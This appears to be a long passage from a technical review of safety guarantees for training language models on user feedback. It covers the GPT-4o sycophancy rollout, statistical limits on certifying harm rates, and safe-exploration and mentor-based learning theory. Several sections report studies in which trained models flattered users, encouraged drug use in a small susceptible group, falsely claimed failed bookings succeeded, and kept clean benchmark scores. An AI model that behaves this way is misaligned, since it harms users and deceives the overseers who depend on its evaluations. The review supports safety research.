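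### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, combined a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the good test results against a few testers' impressions, and it decided to launch the update.

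The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the update for up to five days, the first three without correction. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem. That account attributes the model's behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

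OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company knows how much of the change it caused. The company also monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend, so feedback may have helped expose the problem as well as create it.

### If approval had been the safety measure

Suppose OpenAI had released the update under one of the guarantees in the earlier sections and measured safety by user approval. OpenAI gives no approval rates, so say users approve of 80% of the old version's responses and 82% of the new one's.

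- With $\alpha = 0.05$, a cumulative guarantee sets the floor at 76%. Each response from the old version adds 0.04 to the safety budget on average, and each response from the new one adds 0.06. The more sycophantic model would have earned the system more room to explore.
- A per-round guarantee would stop a flattering response only on prompts where users tend to dislike flattery.
- The update would satisfy a policy-level guarantee. A high-confidence test like the one in HC-RLHF would probably approve it too, and testing more users would make approval more certain.
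- Conformal policy control, which has a marginal guarantee, would see less "harm" from the new version than from the old. It would probably raise its limit on the likelihood ratio until the limit no longer changed anything.

A ratio limit that the operator fixes in advance doesn't depend on approval, so it would have helped, but the operator would still not have known that anything was wrong. If the old version flattered the user in 5% of its responses to some prompt and the final ratio could not exceed 2, the new version could do so in at most 10%.

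As a remedy, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and it committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied this kind of training in simulation. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed without the users seeing it, and they tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot admitted the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging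 drug use and claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while the other 98% got appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training.

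The team tried two main remedies. The first mixed in standard safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The second used GPT-4o-mini to remove problematic conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

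These results depend on simulated users. In the main experiment, the descriptions of the susceptible users hinted that they were gullible, though the effect persisted without the hint. The study therefore shows that training can find such users if they exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are. The model also explored only through its ordinary random variation, not deliberately. Williams and colleagues expect better exploration to make manipulation more effective, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explore actively with approval as the reward.

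### How strongly real people favour agreement

Real preferences for agreement are usually much weaker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded responses from three datasets of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, the preferred response was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, which uses Anthropic's crowdworkers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

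The exceptions matter for deployed systems because, of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are the most like a chatbot's live users. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The gap in Chatbot Arena also grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high.

Even a weak preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that whether training increases or decreases agreement depends on how agreement correlates with the learned reward in the starting model's responses. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and agreeing responses score 0.2 points higher but are otherwise no different. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an agreeing response then wins only 55% of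 comparisons. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. Agreement rises from 30% to 54% at $\beta = 0.2$, and to 99.99% at $\beta = 0.02$. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents such an increase, but applying it requires a way to recognize agreement.

Other evidence suggests that most sycophancy does not come from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks at each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example responses, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had afterward. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open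 Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that dropping a stated answer when the user objects is largely absent from models trained only on ordinary text but present in every later version tested.

These open models did not learn from live users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the results don't rule out harm from the ratings signal that OpenAI added. They do suggest that a trusted model may already be sycophantic, in which case a floor based on that model would permit its existing level of flattery.

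### Harm that the user cannot report

Sometimes the person who is harmed is not the one giving feedback. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated its responses 9% higher in quality than those who got a non-sycophantic one. They were also 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The experiment measured intentions, not what people did afterwards. But if they failed to apologize, some of the harm would fall on the other person in the conflict, who never saw the chatbot and could not rate it.

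Other harm appears only later. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for the risk that users would form false beliefs or act against their own values. Even the most common type of severe risk appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs up than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Frequent updates make such delays a bigger problem. If a company releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does with Composer, harm that takes a week to appear shows up about 33 versions later.

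Users also can't report a false claim they believe. The simulated users who got a false booking confirmation gave good ratings because they could not see that the tool had failed. Paid annotators have the same difficulty with technical subjects. Under the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines, they should treat questions that require expert knowledge of coding, finance or physics as unmarkable, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that medical, legal and financial uses need additional specialist labels. Both the user and a generalist annotator could miss a wrong dose in a confident, well-written answer.

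### Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

An operator can avoid some of these problems by letting users say what they like and asking other people what is harmful. PKU-SafeRLHF shows how this can work on a large scale. Annotators, with GPT-4's help, labelled 265,000 responses for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The project also collected 166,800 preference pairs, each judged for helpfulness, for harmlessness and overall. In the database example, annotators judged the first response more helpful and the second more harmless, a difference that an overall preference alone would not show.

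Ji and colleagues trained three models both ways and compared each with its starting version:

| Model | More helpful: combined / separate labels | More harmless: combined / separate labels |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% / 87.3% | 86.1% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% / 87.4% | 88.6% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% / 87.8% | 86.8% / 92.5% |

Models trained on separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness did better every time, but they were trained with Safe RLHF and the others with ordinary RLHF, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the labels. Dai and colleagues provide more direct evidence that separate questions are easier to answer. Their crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness, but only 61.65% when one judgment had to cover both.

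Separate labels work best for harm to third parties. One PKU-SafeRLHF prompt asks how to spread false rumours about a neighbour who is running for mayor. The user might well approve of detailed instructions, but an annotator can take the neighbour's side and label them unsafe. Annotators are less useful for delayed harm, because they don't know what the user will do next. They can also recognize convincing falsehoods only if they know the subject.

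They also count only what the guidelines define as harm. None of the 19 categories specifically covers flattery or unwarranted agreement, although the worst cases might qualify as psychological harm. On the severity scale, an individual's death is moderate and only harm to groups is severe, so an operator who limited only severe harm would permit a response that recommends a fatal dose to one person.

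Human feedback can also come too late when exploration involves live users. An annotator who labels a response after the user has read it can protect only later users. Protecting the first user requires checking the response before it appears, but users will rarely wait for a human reviewer. In practice, a cost model or classifier has to decide whether to show it.

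## Whether averages protect against rare or irreversible harm

An operator with a perfect classifier for harm would still have to decide how much harm to allow. Some researchers treat harm as a quantity to add up, weigh against benefits and keep below a limit. Others hold that nothing makes up for a grave harm, so no number of good responses should justify risking one.

### The case for a budget and the case against

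In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) states the budget view as a rule. Let $L$ be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. A company should release the model if the odds that it is unsafe are at most $1/L$. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the probability that the model is unsafe has to be below about 1%. This approach can also count the harm of waiting, because people keep using the old model during a delay, and it may harm them more often than the new one would. A rule that forbade every risk of grave harm would forbid the old model too.

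Kaur compares this with the history of medicine. Early drug regulators treated small trials with no observed side effects as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. Regulators kept relying on trials but began to require that they be large enough to support companies' claims.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), however, point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. A conservative bandit's floor counts good rounds as making up for bad ones, so it can permit 50,000 nearly worthless rounds in a million.

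This objection rules out measures that let good responses cancel harmful ones, but not measures that count only the harmful ones. A harm rate is of the second kind, because a harmless response adds zero to the count however good it is. The remaining disputes are about how low the count has to be and whether it matters who is harmed.

### What a clean test shows

If a model's harm rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent responses are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. After $n$ harmless responses, an operator can therefore be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about $3/n$. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given a painkiller. If none had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate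 was below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected about 16 cases anyway, so they added a comparison group. For a new policy, the trusted model could provide the comparison.

Conformal calibration has a similar floor. Suppose all $n$ labelled responses have equal weight, the maximum loss is 1 and none is harmful. The method of Prinster and colleagues adds one imaginary harmful response, so the adjusted harm rate is $1/(n+1)$. This is within the tolerance $\alpha$ only if $n$ is at least $1/\alpha - 1$.

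| Harm rate to certify | Clean responses for 95% confidence | Clean responses for conformal calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 9,999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99,999 |

Conformal calibration needs only a third as many responses because its guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds only on average over calibration samples. After 99,999 harmless responses, the 95% upper bound is still 3 in 100,000. Each harmful response in the sample raises the required number of responses by another $1/\alpha$, and unequal weights raise it further. If the largest possible weight is five times the average, a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 requires at least about 500,000 responses.

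Even a safe model often fails a test this strict. If the limit is 1 harmful response in 100,000 and the model's true rate is half that, all 299,572 responses will be clean only 22% of the time. If its true rate is one-tenth of the limit, they will all be clean 74% of the time. After one harmful response, the operator needs about 474,000 responses in total for the same confidence. But if the operator plans from the start to stop at 299,572 responses if all are clean and otherwise continue to 474,000, an unsafe model gets two chances to pass, and a model exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

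*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) removes this problem with a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The bound is on the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. If an agent has already deleted a database in testing, the developer can fix that or plan for it, and the remaining worry is a new kind of failure. The paper also shows how a cheap automatic judge can replace some human labels while keeping the bound valid. But until testing has found a failure, any failure would be new, so this bound can't be lower than the rule of three allows.

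All these numbers assume independent responses and accurate labels. Test prompts often come in families, and similarly worded prompts provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Kaur's correction divides the number of prompts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a family and $\rho$ the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the operator needs about 570,000 responses instead of 300,000.

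Incomplete labels also increase the required sample size, which doubles if annotators miss half of all harm at random. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers of a study that found no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they included and how long they followed them. But *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* found that three of 37 studies of such programs for young people suggested there had been no adverse events without saying how anyone had checked.

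Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts than random sampling can. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign (a planned attempt to make the model misbehave) that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. For distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000, one failed campaign would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 randomly sampled prompts that produce no harmful response. However, a campaign doesn't measure how often ordinary users get harmful responses.

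### Twelve thousand people a week

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each user got one response a week and 1 in 100,000 responses were harmful, there would be 12,000 harmful responses a week, or about 624,000 a year. To expect fewer than one a week, the company would need a harm rate below 1 in 1.2 billion. Certifying that rate would require labeling 3.6 billion responses and finding none harmful, which is three times as many responses as users would get in a week.

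At the same rate, however, a user who gets one response a week has about a 0.05% chance of getting a harmful one during a year, which may be an acceptable risk given the benefit of the other answers. The best argument for budgeting by averages is that everyone takes a small risk and everyone benefits, but this argument works only if the risk is spread over everyone.

### Small groups inside a good average

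Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks about a child's dose of medicine, 1% of the answers to these prompts are harmful, and all other answers are harmless. The overall harm rate is still 1 in 100,000, and 12,000 people a week still get a harmful answer. But all of them are among the 1.2 million who asked about a child's dose, whose risk is 1,000 times the average.

A random test includes few dose questions. Among 300,000 responses, about 300 answer such questions, so a clean result limits the overall rate of harm to 1 in 100,000 but the rate for dose questions only to 1%. If the operator can recognize these questions, testing 300 of them alone gives the same assurance about the group. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) relates its approach to a similar idea, estimating a rare probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. Testing the group separately limits the total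 harm from dose questions with far fewer labels, but it doesn't make asking one any safer. To show that the group's own rate is below 1 in 100,000, the operator needs 300,000 labels from that group.

Drug regulators face the same sample-size problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies within subgroups, such as age or gender groups. With 50 groups of prompts, an operator would need 15 million labels to be 95% confident about each group. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, the operator would need about 35 million, because each group's test could have only a 0.1% chance of error.

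The operator must also know which groups to test. The therapy chatbot studied by Williams and colleagues singled out 2% of simulated users for harmful encouragement. An operator who divided users by age, language and topic might never have isolated those users.

A guarantee for every prompt would avoid the need to choose groups, but most prompts arrive only once. In a test, however, the operator can sample many responses to one prompt. Kaur describes such a test from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 adversarial prompts, and only four prompts, or 1.2%, produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But one of those four disrupted the model in about half of its samples, so anyone who sent it faced a risk far above 1.2%.

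Data alone can't provide a guarantee for prompts that nobody has tested. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that conditional guarantees, which would hold for a particular context, need further assumptions or more conservative bounds. One such assumption is that similar prompts carry similar risks, which is doubtful when changing one digit changes a dose. A fixed limit on the likelihood ratio holds for every prompt, but if the trusted model answers a prompt dangerously 10% of the time, a limit of 5 allows the new model to do so up to 50% of the time.

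### Why thorough exploration ends badly

The calculations above assume that harm in one round does not affect the next. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study what happens if some mistakes are permanent. Their agent acts in an unknown environment that can follow any computable rule. It is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current position.

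The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever. Under that assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. Inaccessible means that, after some time, the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of causing the event. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

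The proof has a simple idea behind it:

1. Take any course of action that the agent has tried only a finite number of times, however badly it went.
2. Some computable environment would have produced exactly the same history but would give maximal rewards forever after one more try.
3. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must try again. By the same argument it never stops trying.
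4. If each try has a fixed chance of causing the event, the event eventually happens. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, the probability of escaping 10,000 tries is about 0.005%.

Their definition of optimality also shows how a performance measure can hide permanent harm. An agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal because no other policy could do better from there.

The theorem applies to agents that are guaranteed to do well in every computable environment, given unlimited time. A policy with a fixed limit on its likelihood ratio has no such guarantee, so the theorem doesn't predict that exploration with a chatbot will end in disaster. But it does rule out the tempting specification of a system that explores until it is sure of the best policy without ever doing anything irreversible. The standard bandit theorems avoid the problem by assuming that nothing the learner does affects later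 rounds.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor could be a person or an existing system that the operator trusts. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero.

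Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design a pessimistic agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a large negative reward, $-L$, is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls to $-1$ or below, and also at random intervals that grow longer over time. They prove that the agent's own policy won't trigger any event that a sufficiently simple program can recognize unless a mentor has triggered it first. This guarantee covers unfamiliar harms that nobody has labelled. However, no computer can run the agent exactly, because it considers every computable environment.

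### Asking before acting

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make the requirement explicit. In round $t$, the learner's choice has a probability $\mu_t$ of avoiding catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. The probability of avoiding it throughout is the product

$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \dots \times \mu_T.$$

The learner can ask a mentor what to do before it acts, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Standard theory requires only that the average regret per round go to zero. Here the total regret must go to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, while the learner asks in a shrinking share of rounds.

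They assume local generalization, which means that using the mentor's action for one input on another lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. Even under this assumption, their first theorem shows that worst-case expected regret approaches 1 for any learner that asks the mentor about a share of inputs that goes to zero. In the worst case, catastrophe therefore becomes almost certain, even though the mentor always avoids it.

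Their construction divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action that reveals nothing about the safe action in any other section. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, $L = 1$ and 1,000 questions, the learner asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong in half of those, it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is about 1 in 77,000. The average risk per round is about 1 in 89,000, which a test with 300,000 labels could barely distinguish from the limit of 1 in 100,000.

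Their positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in the standard setting, which has no catastrophes. One version further requires that inputs not be too concentrated in a few places. The learner mostly follows its current estimate of the mentor's policy, but asks for help unless the new input is close enough to one it asked about earlier that led to the same action. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and closeness to earlier inputs limits the risk of each one, so the total regret goes to zero.

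The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this to environments where actions have lasting effects and the learner also wants high rewards. The regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. The average regret and the share of rounds with a question therefore still go to zero.

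### Asking for help with 1.2 billion responses

This formula gives a rough idea of what asking would involve for a service with 1.2 billion responses a week. The table ignores constants and assumes a mentor spends five minutes on each question and works 40 hours a week.

| Dimensions | Share of responses that need a mentor | Questions a week | Mentors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 6.4 million | 13,000 |
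| 10 | 39% | 460 million | 970,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.08 billion | 2.3 million |

With as many dimensions as a typical text embedding, nearly every response would need a mentor. Even with ten dimensions, a full year of running would lower the share of responses that need one only from 39% to 32%. Plaut and colleagues call the growth "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also has to recognize unfamiliar inputs perfectly, which no existing method does. They expect that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions to the mentor. A company with a trusted model has plenty of data.

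The mentor's own safety is a bigger obstacle at this scale. To have a 99% chance of getting through 1.2 billion responses without irreparable harm, a mentor would need a harm rate below about 1 in 120 billion. If its rate is 1 in 100,000, that chance is practically zero, and any learner matches it. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is trivial in such cases and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a nearly always safe mentor.

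Their other guarantee is more useful for a service with many users. It bounds the sum of the extra risks instead of the difference between the products, so it limits the expected number of irreparable harms beyond those the mentor would cause. Counting such harms makes sense when harm can be permanent for one user without ending the service for everyone else, and good responses still can't offset the harms counted.

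A company could use the trusted model as the mentor, which would remove the staffing problem. The system would then give the trusted model's response to any unfamiliar prompt, whereas a conservative bandit with a large surplus may explore on such prompts. The system would also repeat the trusted model's mistakes on those prompts.

Human mentors become practical if they check only the exploratory responses. The Google DeepMind experiment matched offline training with fewer than 20,000 comparisons of two responses each. Checking 40,000 responses at five minutes each would take about 83 weeks of full-time work, and would require less than a seventh of the labels needed to certify one policy at a harm rate of 1 in 100,000. But users would have to wait for their answers, and mentors would not check the responses the updated policy later gives to everyone else.

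## What the safety guarantees cost in samples

A learner learns more slowly if it falls back on the trusted response, stays well inside a limit, or asks many people about each response. Researchers measure the slowdown either as extra regret over a run of fixed length or as extra judgments needed to reach a given quality. It ranges from negligible to prohibitive, depending mainly on how strict the limit is and whether the best permitted choice lies right at that limit.

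### What a cumulative floor adds

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB, their algorithm with a floor on total reward, has regret of at most about

$$\sqrt{KT} + \frac{K}{\alpha v_{\text{old}}}$$

after $T$ rounds with $K$ alternatives to the existing option, leaving out constants and logarithms. An ordinary bandit algorithm has the first term too. The second is the price of the floor, and apart from the logarithms it doesn't grow with time. Its denominator is the amount that each trusted round adds to the safety budget, so halving $\alpha$ doubles the price. Saving up a budget before exploring at all would instead multiply the first term by $1/(\alpha v_{\text{old}})$, which is a factor of 40 if $\alpha = 0.05$ and $v_{\text{old}} = 0.5$.

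No algorithm can avoid the price altogether. Wu and colleagues also show that for any algorithm that meets the floor, there is some set of rewards for which its expected regret is at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51.5\,\alpha v_{\text{old}}},\ \frac{\sqrt{KT}}{7.2}\right\}.$$

The following values are for 16 alternatives, a million rounds and $v_{\text{old}} = 0.5$:

| $\alpha$ | Added to the budget per trusted round | Minimum regret from the floor | Minimum regret from learning | Rounds until learning costs more |
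|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 12 | 557 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 621 | 557 | 1.2 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 6,214 | 557 | 124 million |

A company that can lose 5% of its revenue therefore needs almost no extra samples to guarantee the floor. The last row has the same small allowance as a floor on harm with $\alpha = 0.05$ and a trusted model that harms one user in 1,000. In that row, the floor requires far more samples than the learning does. But the theorem assumes noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a rare yes-or-no harm label has much less noise than that, so the row probably overstates the number of samples a floor on harm would need.

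The lower bound is the same if the algorithm has to meet the floor only at the end of the run, so in the worst case, enforcing it in every round is not much harder. But in simulations, an algorithm that had to meet the floor only in the final round did significantly better than Conservative UCB because it could explore early.

The extra regret also depends on how good the trusted option already is. Suppose one alternative is the best choice and the other 15 are each 0.4 points worse. Wu and colleagues' more detailed bound on the extra regret is about nine times smaller if the trusted option is 0.02 points behind the best than if it is 0.4 points behind. A floor therefore adds the least regret when a company's trusted model is nearly as good as anything it might find, which is also when the company has the least reason to explore.

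Learning from comparisons seems to make the floor more expensive. For MaxInP-BC, the conservative dueling algorithm that assumes scores are weighted sums of features, Deb and colleagues prove that the added regret is at most of order

$$\frac{\Delta\, d^2}{\kappa^2 \alpha^2 \underline{s}^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\Delta$ is the furthest the trusted response can be behind the best, and $\underline{s}$ is its lowest possible preference score. This term doesn't grow with time either, apart from logarithms, but it contains $\alpha^2$ instead of $\alpha$, so halving $\alpha$ quadruples it. The remaining symbol, $\kappa$, is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the range of possible score differences. If scores can differ by at most 1 point, $1/\kappa^2$ is 26. If they can differ by 5 points, it is about 22,600, because a comparison that one side nearly always wins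 provides very little information. Deb and colleagues have no matching lower bound, so a better algorithm might avoid some of this.

The other algorithm, BTIGW-BC, also needs a fixed number of extra samples for its safety guarantee if it chooses among a finite number of candidate scoring functions. For richer sets of functions, that number can grow with the predictor's total error.

### When the best choice lies on the safety limit

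Enforcing a safety limit in every round doesn't have to slow learning much. Khezeli and Bitar prove that the regret of their mixing algorithm grows at most as $\sqrt{T}\log T$, which is close to the best possible rate for linear bandits without a safety limit. But in their problem the reward also measures safety, so the best action is also the safest, and its reward is comfortably above the safety floor.

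Amani and colleagues allow reward and safety to conflict. If the best safe action satisfies the safety limit by a known margin, their algorithm's regret over $T$ rounds still grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If that action lies exactly on the limit, or the margin is unknown, their bound grows as $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

The slower rate comes from having to find out where the limit is:

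1. The learner spends its first $N$ rounds on random actions that are certain to be safe. These rounds can cost about $N$ in regret.
2. It then knows the position of the limit with an error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$.
3. To be safe, it has to stay about that far inside the limit, so it loses about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in each later round, or $T/\sqrt{N}$ in total.

The total is $N + T/\sqrt{N}$. For a million rounds, this is about 33,000 when $N$ is 1,000, 20,000 when $N$ is 10,000, and about 103,000 when $N$ is 100,000. The best choice of $N$ and the resulting total both grow as $T^{2/3}$. If there is a gap, the learner can stop its initial exploration once the error is smaller than the gap. The number of rounds this takes is proportional to one over the gap squared and barely depends on how long the run lasts.

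The $T^{2/3}$ rate is an upper bound for one algorithm, and Amani and colleagues left open in 2019 whether it could be improved. They also tried a version that estimates the gap during the run and stops exploring early if the estimate allows. This version did better in simulation, but they did not prove a better bound for it.

For a language model, the slower case is probably the normal one, because when helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, the most helpful permitted policy is usually as risky as the limits allow. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* simulates an artificial problem in which the best permitted policy lies exactly on all three safety limits.

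Khezeli and Bitar compared a per-round limit with a cumulative one in 250 simulations, with the floor set at 80% of the baseline's reward. Their algorithm did not fall below the floor in any round, while CLUCB, which has only a cumulative guarantee, did so early on. CLUCB's looser guarantee let its regret grow more slowly at first. The growth in regret for Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm then slowed as it needed less exploration.

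### From responses to human judgments

ZO-LBPG, the constrained training method that keeps every policy within its limits, has a much steeper theoretical price. Suppose the operator wants a final policy whose helpfulness is within roughly $\epsilon$ of the best permitted. According to *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the number of responses then grows as $\epsilon^{-6}$ and the number of human judgments as $\epsilon^{-8}$, leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. The exponents add up as follows:

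1. **Updates.** The algorithm needs about $\epsilon^{-2}$ updates.
2. **Responses per update.** The weight of a constraint is $\eta/m$, where $m$ is its margin, so an error of $e$ in the margin changes the weight by about $\eta e/m^2$. Both $\eta$ and the smallest margins are proportional to $\epsilon$, which makes this change about $e/\epsilon$. To keep it below $\epsilon$, the algorithm has to know the margin to within about $\epsilon^2$. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so each update needs about $\epsilon^{-4}$ of them, for a total of $\epsilon^{-6}$.
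3. **Judges per response.** Each response needs about $\epsilon^{-2}$ judges, which brings the total to $\epsilon^{-8}$ judgments.

The third step is necessary because the formula that turns the share of approving judges into a score is curved. If the true share is 73%, the true score is 1. But the share varies from one group of judges to another, and the scores computed from it average about 1.012 with groups of 100 judges and about 1.003 with groups of 400. Only more judges per response can reduce this error, because similar responses all have errors in the same direction and collecting more of them doesn't cancel those errors out.

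Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number of responses by 64 and the number of judgments by 256. The extra factor of $\epsilon^{-2}$ in the judgments comes from learning from people rather than from the safety requirement, since an earlier safe method that observes exact numerical scores also needs about $\epsilon^{-6}$ responses.

According to the paper, these leading terms do not depend on $d$, the number of parameters being trained. But the full bound on judgments has a second term that grows as $d^5\epsilon^{-7}$. Apart from constants, this second term is larger than the leading term unless $\epsilon$ is below $1/d^5$, which is 1 in 32,768 with 8 parameters. With a million parameters, $1/d^5$ is $10^{-30}$, so the leading term is not useful for estimating how many judgments it takes to train a whole model.

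Adding constraints raises the bound on the number of judgments. Its leading term also contains $1/c^6$, where $c$ is the constant that sets the guaranteed margin. Going from one constraint to two makes $c$ at least 72 times smaller, which multiplies this factor by at least 139 billion. All these judgment counts are upper bounds, and the method may need far fewer in practice.

### Two tests with simulated comparisons

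Deb and colleagues tested each of their algorithms against the same method without the safety test. Each experiment had 50 runs of 10,000 comparisons each, using artificial items and simulated choices. The trusted item was worse than 14% of the candidates in the first experiment and 10% in the second. The safety ratio is the total preference score of the better item in each pair, divided by the trusted item's total.

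| | MaxInP-BC | BTIGW-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per round | 50 | 40 |
| Required safety ratio | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest ratio without the safety test | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Time below the floor without it | about 100 rounds | about 190 rounds |
| Lowest ratio with the safety test | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret, relative to no safety test | 1.39 | 2.69 |
| Regret of always showing the trusted item, relative to no safety test | 4.9 | 6.6 |

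The ratios are averages over the 50 runs, so an individual run may have fallen below the floor even when the average did not.

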